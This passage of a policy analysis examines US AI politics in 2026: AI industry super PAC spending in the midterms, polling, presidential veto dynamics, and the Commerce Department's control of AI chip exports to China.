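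| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that its money worked better. An article carried by Rep. Lieu's office reported that 25 of the group's first 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost. A group that picks likely winners will have a good record whether or not its advertisements change any votes, and it may still gain access to the people it backed.

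The clearest test of campaign spending was a June primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him. Negative advertising may be more effective per dollar, or he might have lost regardless of the spending. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who also lost.

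The group's advertisements often didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the group copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections. Ads about immigration or the economy may help a candidate win, but they can't persuade the public that AI needs lighter rules. The candidates the group supports may not side with its donors either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after his election. After the group had spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, he endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

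The fight over Bores also hurt the winning side. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million to Leading the Future but backed out after OpenAI employees objected. Another donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself in October. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis which found that the two AI networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections. Primaries draw fewer voters, so the same money has more influence. The Intercept's reporter also thought the groups had pulled back once they saw how the public felt about AI and data centers.

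Public First's most useful victories may be the elections of people who know how to write AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, will join the House in January. The House has had few members who have helped get an AI safety law enacted, though their arrival won't change the number of votes needed in the Senate.

### Why existing policy usually survives

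*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best-known study of lobbying's effects, found that money matters less than most campaign reformers believe. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed lobbyists and officials on the different sides, measured each side's resources and checked whether policy had changed. About six in ten issues saw no change after four years, and the side with more money had little better than an even chance of winning.

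They explained the weak effect of money partly by how sides form. A large company rarely lobbies alone, and its opponents often include other large companies, so the two sides may have fairly equal resources. Existing policy also reflects earlier fights, so powerful groups have often shaped it already. Anyone who wants to change it must hold lawmakers' attention and win at every stage, while defenders can block the change at any one of them. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

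To apply this to AI, one has to ask who was defending existing policy. It wasn't always industry.

| Proposal | Policy it would change | Reported lobbying on all subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | States may regulate AI | $36 million by eight technology companies, January–June 2025 | Senate removed it |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Officials decide which chip sales to allow | $3.3 million by Nvidia, July–December 2025 | Negotiators dropped it |
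| Three chip bills, 2026 | Officials decide most chip and toolmaking exports | $2.15 million by Nvidia, July–September 2026 | Leaders agreed to include them; not yet law on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | No general federal safety duties for frontier developers | Companies on several sides | Introduced; sponsor rewriting it |

The moratorium on state AI laws fits the theory best. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying* (Minkin, 2025) found that large technology companies heavily backed it while spending record sums. But the companies were asking for change, and they lost. A second attempt that year also failed. If money alone decided these fights, Congress would have blocked state AI laws in 2025.

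Nvidia had the easier job in 2025 because it was defending existing policy and had White House support. It lost much of that support in 2026, and a larger lobbying budget didn't make up for the loss.

Opponents of new frontier safety duties have the advantage even if supporters outspend them. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." An industry group can therefore block a bill without persuading the public or electing a majority. It can help keep 41 senators from voting for cloture, or make one part of the bill controversial enough to delay it until the Congress ends.

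The 2009 study is a limited guide to AI legislation. It predates super PACs, which followed court rulings in 2010, so it can't show what effect a threat to spend $8 million in a member's primary would have. Its sample also left out proposals that never attracted lobbyists, including any that members dropped because they expected a fight. The two chip cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of money. This limited evidence suggests that lobbying helped opponents use the obstacles Congress already puts in front of a bill, but rarely created those obstacles.

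### What the polls asked

In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing "too fast," and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey that the Los Angeles Times cited in February, 58% of respondents were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

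These polls are good evidence that people are uneasy about AI, but weak evidence that they support any particular bill. People can answer "too fast" because they worry about losing their jobs, about chatbots' effects on children, or about human extinction. The question also leaves out tradeoffs. People might answer differently if asked whether to slow American developers while Chinese ones continued.

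In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported.

The 56% figure combines AI with data centers, which many voters associate with higher electricity bills. Voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers on the same day, so a large part of the 56% may have been thinking about data centers. A voter could also call several issues "major" without ranking them. HR NEWS reported shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes.

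*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer newsletter, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That can be true even if the exit poll is right, because most people who call an issue a major factor would have voted for the same party anyway. If 56% of voters cared a lot about AI and one in twenty of them switched parties because of it, 2.8% of all voters would have switched. If 60% of those switchers went to the Democrats and 40% to the Republicans, the Democrats would gain a net 0.56% of the vote. The margin between the parties would then move by about 1.1 percentage points, which would change the result only in very close races.

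Members of Congress may still respond to the 56%. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects them to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Even without proof that AI decided the last election, members could worry that it might decide the next one. That worry would give them a reason to support some AI law in 2027, but not any particular one.

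### Why public support has not produced a law

Even people who favor regulation have treated frontier AI safety as a low priority compared with the cost of living or a war. Members of Congress lose few votes by doing nothing about it, but may attract an opponent with millions of dollars if they support a specific bill, so they have a reason to endorse "guardrails" and avoid the details. Electricity bills, which the December permitting law addressed, were different because voters could connect their rising bills to a data center in their own town.

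Public demands are also vague. Bills that respond to them range from incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and supporters of any of these bills can cite the same poll result. According to POGO, the American Action Forum, a policy institute, classed about half of the AI bills on its list for the current Congress as attempts to reduce harm. Members can sponsor one of these and truthfully tell voters that they have acted, even if the bill never gets a hearing.

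Broad agreement in principle can then fail to produce 60 votes for any bill. Suppose 70 senators want a federal safety law, but 25 will vote only for one that overrides state laws, another 25 only for one that leaves stricter state laws in place, and 20 would accept either. Each version would get at most 45 votes and fail, even though a poll would find that a large majority of the Senate supports regulation. Real senators are more flexible than this, but according to AP, lawmakers had not settled the question of state laws by 4 December.

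More public pressure would help make AI bills a higher priority in Congress, but lawmakers can agree on a text only by negotiating. Lau and colleagues report that a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members and plans to help write AI bills. Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development. It modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, whose demand was simple enough for any voter to understand. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, but Congress never enacted a freeze.

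## The president's signature and the votes needed without it

A frontier safety bill with the support of 60 senators would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump wants a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and he opposes most measures that might slow American developers, but he has left some room for a deal.

### What Trump has asked for and ruled out

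Trump's clearest request is for preemption. In November 2025 he called for "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The White House repeated the request in its March 2026 framework.

Trump has been less consistent about safety rules. In an April 2026 interview, he said there "should be" a kill switch for AI but gave no details (Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI*, 2026). On 13 September, after several AI executives called for slower development, he said, "We can put guardrails," but complained that critics were raising "things that won't happen" (TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

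The next day Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had given one answer that weekend when he warned of a commercial "race to the bottom," according to The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but a law could slow them all down.

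Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Prosecutors can charge a company that commits a crime, but regulators lack the general authority over frontier models that the safety bills would give them.

Basu (2026) argued in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him credit. If so, more warnings about extinction are unlikely to persuade him. A bill's sponsors might do better to argue that a serious accident would damage the American lead in AI that he wants to protect.

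On 29 September Trump promised to "never stifle" AI, then signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six companies. Its steps include internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord also states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026: *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That statement is the closest Trump has come to endorsing a frontier safety law.

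On chips, Eastland reports that Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation from China. But he may still not want Congress to write a ban into law, because he could then no longer offer to lift it in talks with China. On both subjects, Trump seems to object less to controls than to losing the power to decide on them.

### How far Republicans followed him

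Speaker Mike Johnson stayed close to Trump on frontier models. In March he wanted a single national framework but urged the government to "resist the siren song of control" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). In September he told companies to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, ignoring the competition problem Amodei had described. Hours before the pact, he said of AI guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). He later mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, but the pact left enforcement unclear (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

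Johnson mainly argued that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. That is a serious objection to the Sanders-Casar ban but a weak one to the FRONTIER Act, which contains no moratorium. Johnson was more willing to legislate on chips and backed adding chip restrictions to the defense bill.

Senate Republicans were more divided. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's "hoax" description, Roll Call reported. He wanted the industry to write its own rules first, and then Congress "could codify some of them." Tillis is retiring and won't have a vote in 2027.

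John Kennedy of Louisiana went further and asked the Senate on 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require advanced models to have a kill switch, which the companies would control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was too open-ended and might cover software that doctors use to check prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

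One objection was enough to stop the bill, so the episode doesn't show how many Republicans would have voted for it. Paul's complaint was about the bill's breadth, not loyalty to Trump. A computing threshold like the FRONTIER Act's would have addressed much of his complaint.

House Republicans defied the White House more openly on chips. When Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, attacked Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act in January, Mast replied, "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want." Roll Call reported that Mast also presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits on the best chips. That framing let Republicans oppose Sacks without openly opposing Trump.

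### The votes in January 2027

Democrats will have 56 senators, counting independents such as Bernie Sanders, and at least 259 representatives, according to Lau and colleagues. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united.

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
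| House override | 290 | 259 | 31 | About 18% |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

The House count leaves out three seats. If Democrats won all three, a House override would need 28 Republican votes instead of 31. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

Absences make an override easier but not cloture, because an override takes two-thirds of the senators voting, while cloture takes 60 votes however many turn up. If three Republicans stayed away, 65 of the remaining 97 votes would be enough for an override, so Democrats would need nine Republicans instead of eleven. A Republican who dislikes a veto but fears the president can therefore help override it by missing the vote.

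### Why a threat works before any veto

Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has since displayed a red "VETO" hat in the Oval Office and called himself "Veto Corleone," but he also signaled that he was willing to work with Democrats (Reed, 2026, *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power*).

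Suppose a safety bill has 62 supporters in the Senate: all 56 Democrats and six Republicans. It can pass easily if Trump is neutral. If he credibly threatens a veto, the bill is five votes short of an override, and the majority leader may not want to spend a week on it. The six Republicans would also have to anger the president for a bill that probably won't become law. If three of them back out, the bill has 59 votes and fails at cloture without a veto, so the official record doesn't show that Trump stopped it.

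This kind of threat worked well while Republicans controlled the schedule, because Johnson and John Thune had little reason to embarrass a president of their own party. Democratic leaders may want a veto. Lotz (2026), in *The new battle for Congress*, noted that vetoes of popular bills could help Democrats' message in 2028, and Elizabeth Warren has invited Trump to "test that out." But Democrats need at least four Republican votes for cloture, and few Republicans will help write a bill meant to make Trump look bad.

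Jonathan Lewallen, a political scientist who studies veto threats, told Lotz that Trump's threats could become less effective if he kept making them. The administration might then let some bills become law without his signature. That could suit Trump on AI safety, because he would avoid both endorsing a law against dangers he has called a hoax and vetoing something voters like.

### When Congress has overridden him

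Congress overrode a Trump veto once in his first term, on the defense bill for fiscal year 2021. He vetoed the bill on 23 December 2020 because it would rename military bases that honored Confederates and did not repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. The House voted 322 to 87 to override, and the Senate voted 81 to 13.

The defense bill contained the National AI Initiative Act, so one of the broadest AI laws Congress has passed took effect over Trump's veto. The AI provisions had nothing to do with the dispute. Most members wanted to protect the bill, which had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds support before the veto. Trump had also lost the election and had less than a month left in office.

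A stand-alone AI bill would have none of these advantages, and Trump will still have two years left in office in January 2027. In January 2026 the House failed to override his vetoes of two minor bills, on a Colorado water pipeline and tribal land in Florida. Both had passed without recorded opposition, so even a popular bill can lose many Republicans after a veto.

But about 35 House Republicans voted to override the water veto. The same number would be enough for a House override in 2027, when Democrats will have far more seats. An override would be harder in the Senate, where a quarter of Republicans would have to defy Trump.

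The three chip bills are better protected against a veto because they are in the defense bill. Last year's final version passed with 74% of the votes cast in the House and 79% in the Senate, and similar margins would be enough to override a veto this year. However, if the bill reached Trump on 23 December or later, this Congress would end before his ten days to act ran out. He could then block the bill by not signing it, and Congress could not override him. Eastland mentions no veto threat against the bill.

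### What sponsors could do in 2027

| Choice | Republican votes needed | What sponsors might give up | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align with the White House | At least 4 senators | Stricter state laws and tougher enforcement | Democrats abandon the bill |
| Attach the text to a must-pass bill | At least 4 senators for the whole package | Anything a negotiator strongly opposes | Negotiators remove it in private |
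| Build a two-thirds majority | 11 senators and 31 representatives | Whatever the eleventh senator dislikes | Long talks produce no law |

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March framework, though he acknowledged that they might struggle to do that and satisfy their voters. The bigger problem is that the aims AP listed from the framework, such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs, don't include preventing catastrophes. A bill that followed them closely might get Trump's signature without doing much about frontier risk.

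The September accord is a better place to start. Sponsors could turn its controls and audits into legal duties and quote the line about codifying them. Trump would probably also want the law to override state rules, and that provision would lose the support of Ted Lieu and many other Democrats. If all 44 Republican senators supported the resulting bill, it would need only 16 Democrats for cloture, but Democratic leaders are unlikely to call up a bill that most of their party opposes.

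Sanders still thinks Trump may be persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). This is a reason to negotiate with him, but also to get his agreement in writing and move quickly.

A safety bill attached to the defense bill would be harder to veto, but it would first have to survive private negotiations. In 2025, Trump failed to get an override of state AI laws through those talks. Jack Reed, one of the negotiators, promised to keep it out, and Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the talks who called it a "red line" for Democrats. Republicans could treat strict rules for frontier AI the same way in 2027.

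A two-thirds majority looks more achievable for chip controls than for frontier safety. Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz have each worked on an AI bill with safety provisions, and they could supply the four votes needed for cloture. But they haven't agreed on a text, and an override would need seven more Republicans. The most promising plan is therefore to build a bill around the accord, find four Republican senators to support it, and keep a must-pass bill as a fallback if Trump resists.

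### Is Trump the main obstacle?

Presidential opposition explains the outcomes of the chip bills well, because negotiators dropped the one the White House fought in 2025 and accepted the one it helped write in 2026. It explains the failure of the frontier bills less well, since none became law under President Biden either. Biden had already ordered frontier developers to report their safety tests to the government, so he had little reason to veto a similar bill. But Republicans objected to the 2024 bills, party leaders did not reach an agreement, and the bills ran out of time.

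The Biden years are an imperfect comparison because Biden faced a Republican House during the two years when frontier safety became a major subject, and AI agents had not yet hacked outside companies. Trump also influenced the debate before he returned to office. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which made it harder for Republicans to support similar rules. Frontier bills failed under Biden even though he wasn't hostile to them, but that doesn't show that one could pass under a president who is.

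Trump's own defeats are better evidence of disagreement within Congress. His party controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026, but he still could not get a law overriding state AI rules. In September 2026, Republicans had not agreed on an approach and Democrats seemed ready to wait until January, according to WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). No frontier bill had enough support for Trump to need to veto it.

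In 2027, Democratic leaders will control the schedule in both chambers. If they unite their party and win over four Republican senators, Trump's veto would become the main obstacle to a frontier safety law for the first time.

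## Executive control of chip exports without a new law

President Trump does not need a vote in Congress to change who may buy American AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act, part of a defense bill he signed on 13 August 2018, gave the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wide power over exports of sensitive technology. Since October 2022, two presidents have used that power to restrict chip sales to China, plan limits on sales to most of the world, abandon that plan and let some sales to China resume.

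### What Congress delegated

Under ECRA, BIS can decide which items to control and require licenses to ship them. It can regulate a chip's first export, its resale from one foreign country to another and its transfer within a foreign country, so American rules can still apply after the chip leaves the United States.

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give notice before the rule takes effect, and a court can strike it down as arbitrary. The U.S. Code exempts nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from both these procedures and this type of court review. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but such cases are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend BIS's blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that said ECRA didn't cover allegations of forced labor.

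The previous export law had the same exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called it unnecessary and recommended repealing it, but Congress kept it when it passed ECRA in 2018.

### How BIS controls a chip and licenses a sale

1. BIS writes a technical test, such as a minimum performance score, and publishes it as a rule that can take effect the same day. It can also skip the rule and tell a single company by letter that a product needs a license.
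2. BIS decides which destinations need a license and how officials should treat applications. They may start from a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval or no presumption at all.
3. The exporter applies, naming the buyer, the chip and the quantity. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application, and disputes among them go to interagency committees and, if necessary, to the president.
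4. BIS refuses the license or grants it, usually with conditions.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a license for items other buyers can buy without one. BIS can add a company to the list without changing the rules for any chip.

ECRA sets a goal of about 30 days for a decision but doesn't enforce it. In fiscal year 2023 BIS took 38 days on average and denied 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The low denial rate is weak evidence of how BIS treats AI chip exports, because companies seldom apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse.

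BIS can therefore open a market by changing the presumption in the second step, even though every chip stays on the control list. It did this for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

### From China to the whole world, and back

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were nearly as powerful but had slower connections. A year later, BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, meaning processing power relative to a chip's size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also extended license requirements to more than 40 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen. Nvidia then introduced another chip for China, the H20, in response to the new rules.

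In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could get chips without a license. For many other countries, BIS would normally approve sales up to a national cap. A customer outside the arms-embargoed countries could also receive a small amount each year without a license, equal to about 1,700 advanced chips.

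The Diffusion Rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. The administration kept the older controls on China. It did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, so for 18 months chip exporters that ignored the rule had to rely on the government's promise not to punish them.

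BIS reversed itself even faster on the Entity List. On 29 September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, saying this would close "a significant loophole." Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) links the suspension to trade negotiations with China.

### The H20 and the government's share

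In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion because of the restriction and expected to lose $8 billion in sales in the quarter ending in July. The government reversed its policy that month.

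By the start of August BIS had still issued no H20 licenses. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump on 6 August, and two days later an official said that BIS had begun issuing them, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia scores US export licence win, clears path for AI chip sales* (2025). The timing suggests that the meeting helped but doesn't prove it, since officials had already promised the licenses in July. BIS had also lost staff, and one official called its backlog the longest in more than three decades.

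Trump then said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. There were two strong legal objections:

- **ECRA bans license fees.** The U.S. Code says that "no fee may be charged" for submitting, processing or considering an application. The administration could call the payment a voluntary part of a deal, but a payment that a company makes to get a license looks a lot like a fee.
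- **The Constitution bans taxes on exports.** In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on the services the ship used. A percentage of revenue has the same problem.

### The H200 and an import tariff

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect five weeks later. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each application individually if the chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory speed is under a set limit. AMD's MI325X scores 20,919, so BIS seems to have set the score limit to include it.

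An exporter also has to certify, among other things, that:

- its sales won't delay any order from a US customer
- it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to US customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorized remote users
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample of each shipment

The last condition helps explain how the government can collect its 25%. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the country before they go to China, and the government charges a 25% import tariff on them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Some news reports describe the payment as a condition of the BIS rule, but the rule's summary of its conditions doesn't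 include one.

The import tariff is easier to defend than the H20 arrangement, because it isn't a license fee and the Constitution allows taxes on imports. A challenger could still argue that a tariff on goods that enter the country only to leave it is in effect an export tax. But the courts may never settle the question, because the companies that pay the tariff want their licenses and few others could convince a court that it had harmed them.

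Even if the tariff is legal, the government now earns money from sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds. If the tariff applied to the full price of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, the Treasury would have collected $600 million.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS's October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and much of the demand came from data centers serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

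On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this gap, effective three days later. A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data center that gives companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million points of combined performance. That is the score of 758 H200s or 334 of the newer B200s.

Suppose a data center in Japan rents 700 H200s to a Chinese developer. Each scores 15,832, so the total is about 11.1 million and the data center doesn't need a license. If the developer rents 60 more, the total rises to just over 12 million and the data center needs a license from BIS, even though the chips arrived in Japan legally and haven't moved.

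The threshold is low, since 758 chips each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than four years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a Chinese company could probably rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. It would have trouble training one large model on them, though it could use them to run finished models for its customers.

Sellers must also collect evidence of how a data center checks its customers. If the data center won't provide it, BIS will presume that the seller knows about a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license whatever the chips' use, but companies with US headquarters or parents can file monthly reports instead.

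The rule still allows some chip rentals. It doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as long as the seller reports the arrangement.

The rule had effects almost immediately. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also covers chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad, so Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped some shipments while they waited for licenses.

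BIS also says its 2023 rule already required a license when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This is hard on companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. They would have a reasonable defense if BIS tried to fine them.

### What the licensing records show

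Licensing records are normally confidential. In March 2026, two senior Democrats who had read the first H200 license warned that it endangered national security but couldn't say what was in it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). ECRA makes an exception for Congress, and on 19 November Brian Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee used that exception to publish the records.

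By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, about 26% of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, but none had shipped. *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (Business Today, 2026) and *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) name some of the largest buyers.

| Buyer | Chips approved | When it joined the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
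|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not among the listed buyers the committee named |
| DiDi | Nearly 100,000 | Not among the listed buyers the committee named |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026, after a brief listing in February |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026, after a brief listing in February |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026, after a brief listing in February |

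Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to China's military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). He questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. But only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved its chips. Its share was 17%, which is still a lot for a listed company.

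The records also contain some evidence that BIS showed restraint. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought. The number was the same for Nvidia's sales to Tencent and ByteDance and for AMD's sales to DiDi, which suggests that BIS limited each buyer to 75,000 chips per manufacturer. Such a limit is easy to apply, but it treats a ride-hailing company like DiDi the same as one that the Pentagon has linked to the military. The published accounts don't explain why BIS approved each buyer.

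The committee said that Nvidia had also asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. This claim is a reason to investigate but does not prove that smuggling took place.

The records don't show how many chips China received. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licenses, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank. Nvidia then made its $2.4 billion in licensed sales between late July and late October, and announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, those sales would come to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

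Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. Either most of them were not part of those sales, or one of the figures is wrong. The delay shows that Beijing's import restrictions also limited this trade, so the low number of deliveries is weak evidence that American controls were strict.

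### What executive control does well

BIS can correct a mistake faster than Congress can. It took a year to fix the connection test that Nvidia had designed around, while Congress took about 14 years to revisit its satellite rules. BIS can also write more detailed rules than most members of Congress would want to negotiate. The rule on rented chips came with 132 pages of explanation and legal text.

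But BIS acts quickly only when the administration wants it to. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for about three years before BIS issued a rule stopping them. In its announcement, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to act.

Presidents can also trade access to chips for commitments from other countries. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a license, according to the bureau's *News and Updates*. The country had promised to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centers. A fixed law would make such deals harder, which could be good or bad depending on the deal.

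### What it does badly

Export rules may change before a company ships a product designed around them. Nvidia lost billions of dollars on the H20 because of a three-month restriction. People who want strict controls face the same uncertainty, since a president can also remove a control in a few months.

The secrecy of licensing makes lobbying more effective, because opponents may not learn of a sale until BIS has approved it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found that the government increasingly uses export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security. In September 2026 Chuck Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls" to China.

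The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology leave the country and that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history," Roll Call reported. Some evidence supports this. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to China, the second-largest penalty BIS has ever imposed. But the shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, and punishing past violations doesn't show that the rules for new sales are strict.

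### What a statute would fix

| Problem | What Congress could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden reversals | Ban some sales until Congress lifts the ban | Officials would decide on every chip the ban doesn't cover |
| Secrecy | Require BIS to publish licenses or notify Congress | Officials could give thin reasons |
| Lobbying and trade talks | Stop presidents from offering the best chips in a deal | Companies would lobby Congress, and BIS over the details |
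| Doubts about power over rented chips | Grant the power explicitly | BIS would still have to find out who the real customer is |
| Slow licensing and weak enforcement | Provide more staff and raise the maximum fines | BIS's leaders could still delay or choose not to act |

A statute would mainly make reversals harder, because a future president could not undo a statutory ban on the best chips with just a rule or a letter, as happened with the H20. The ban's effect would depend on how long it lasted and which chips it covered. The three chip bills in the defense bill were not yet law on 6 December.

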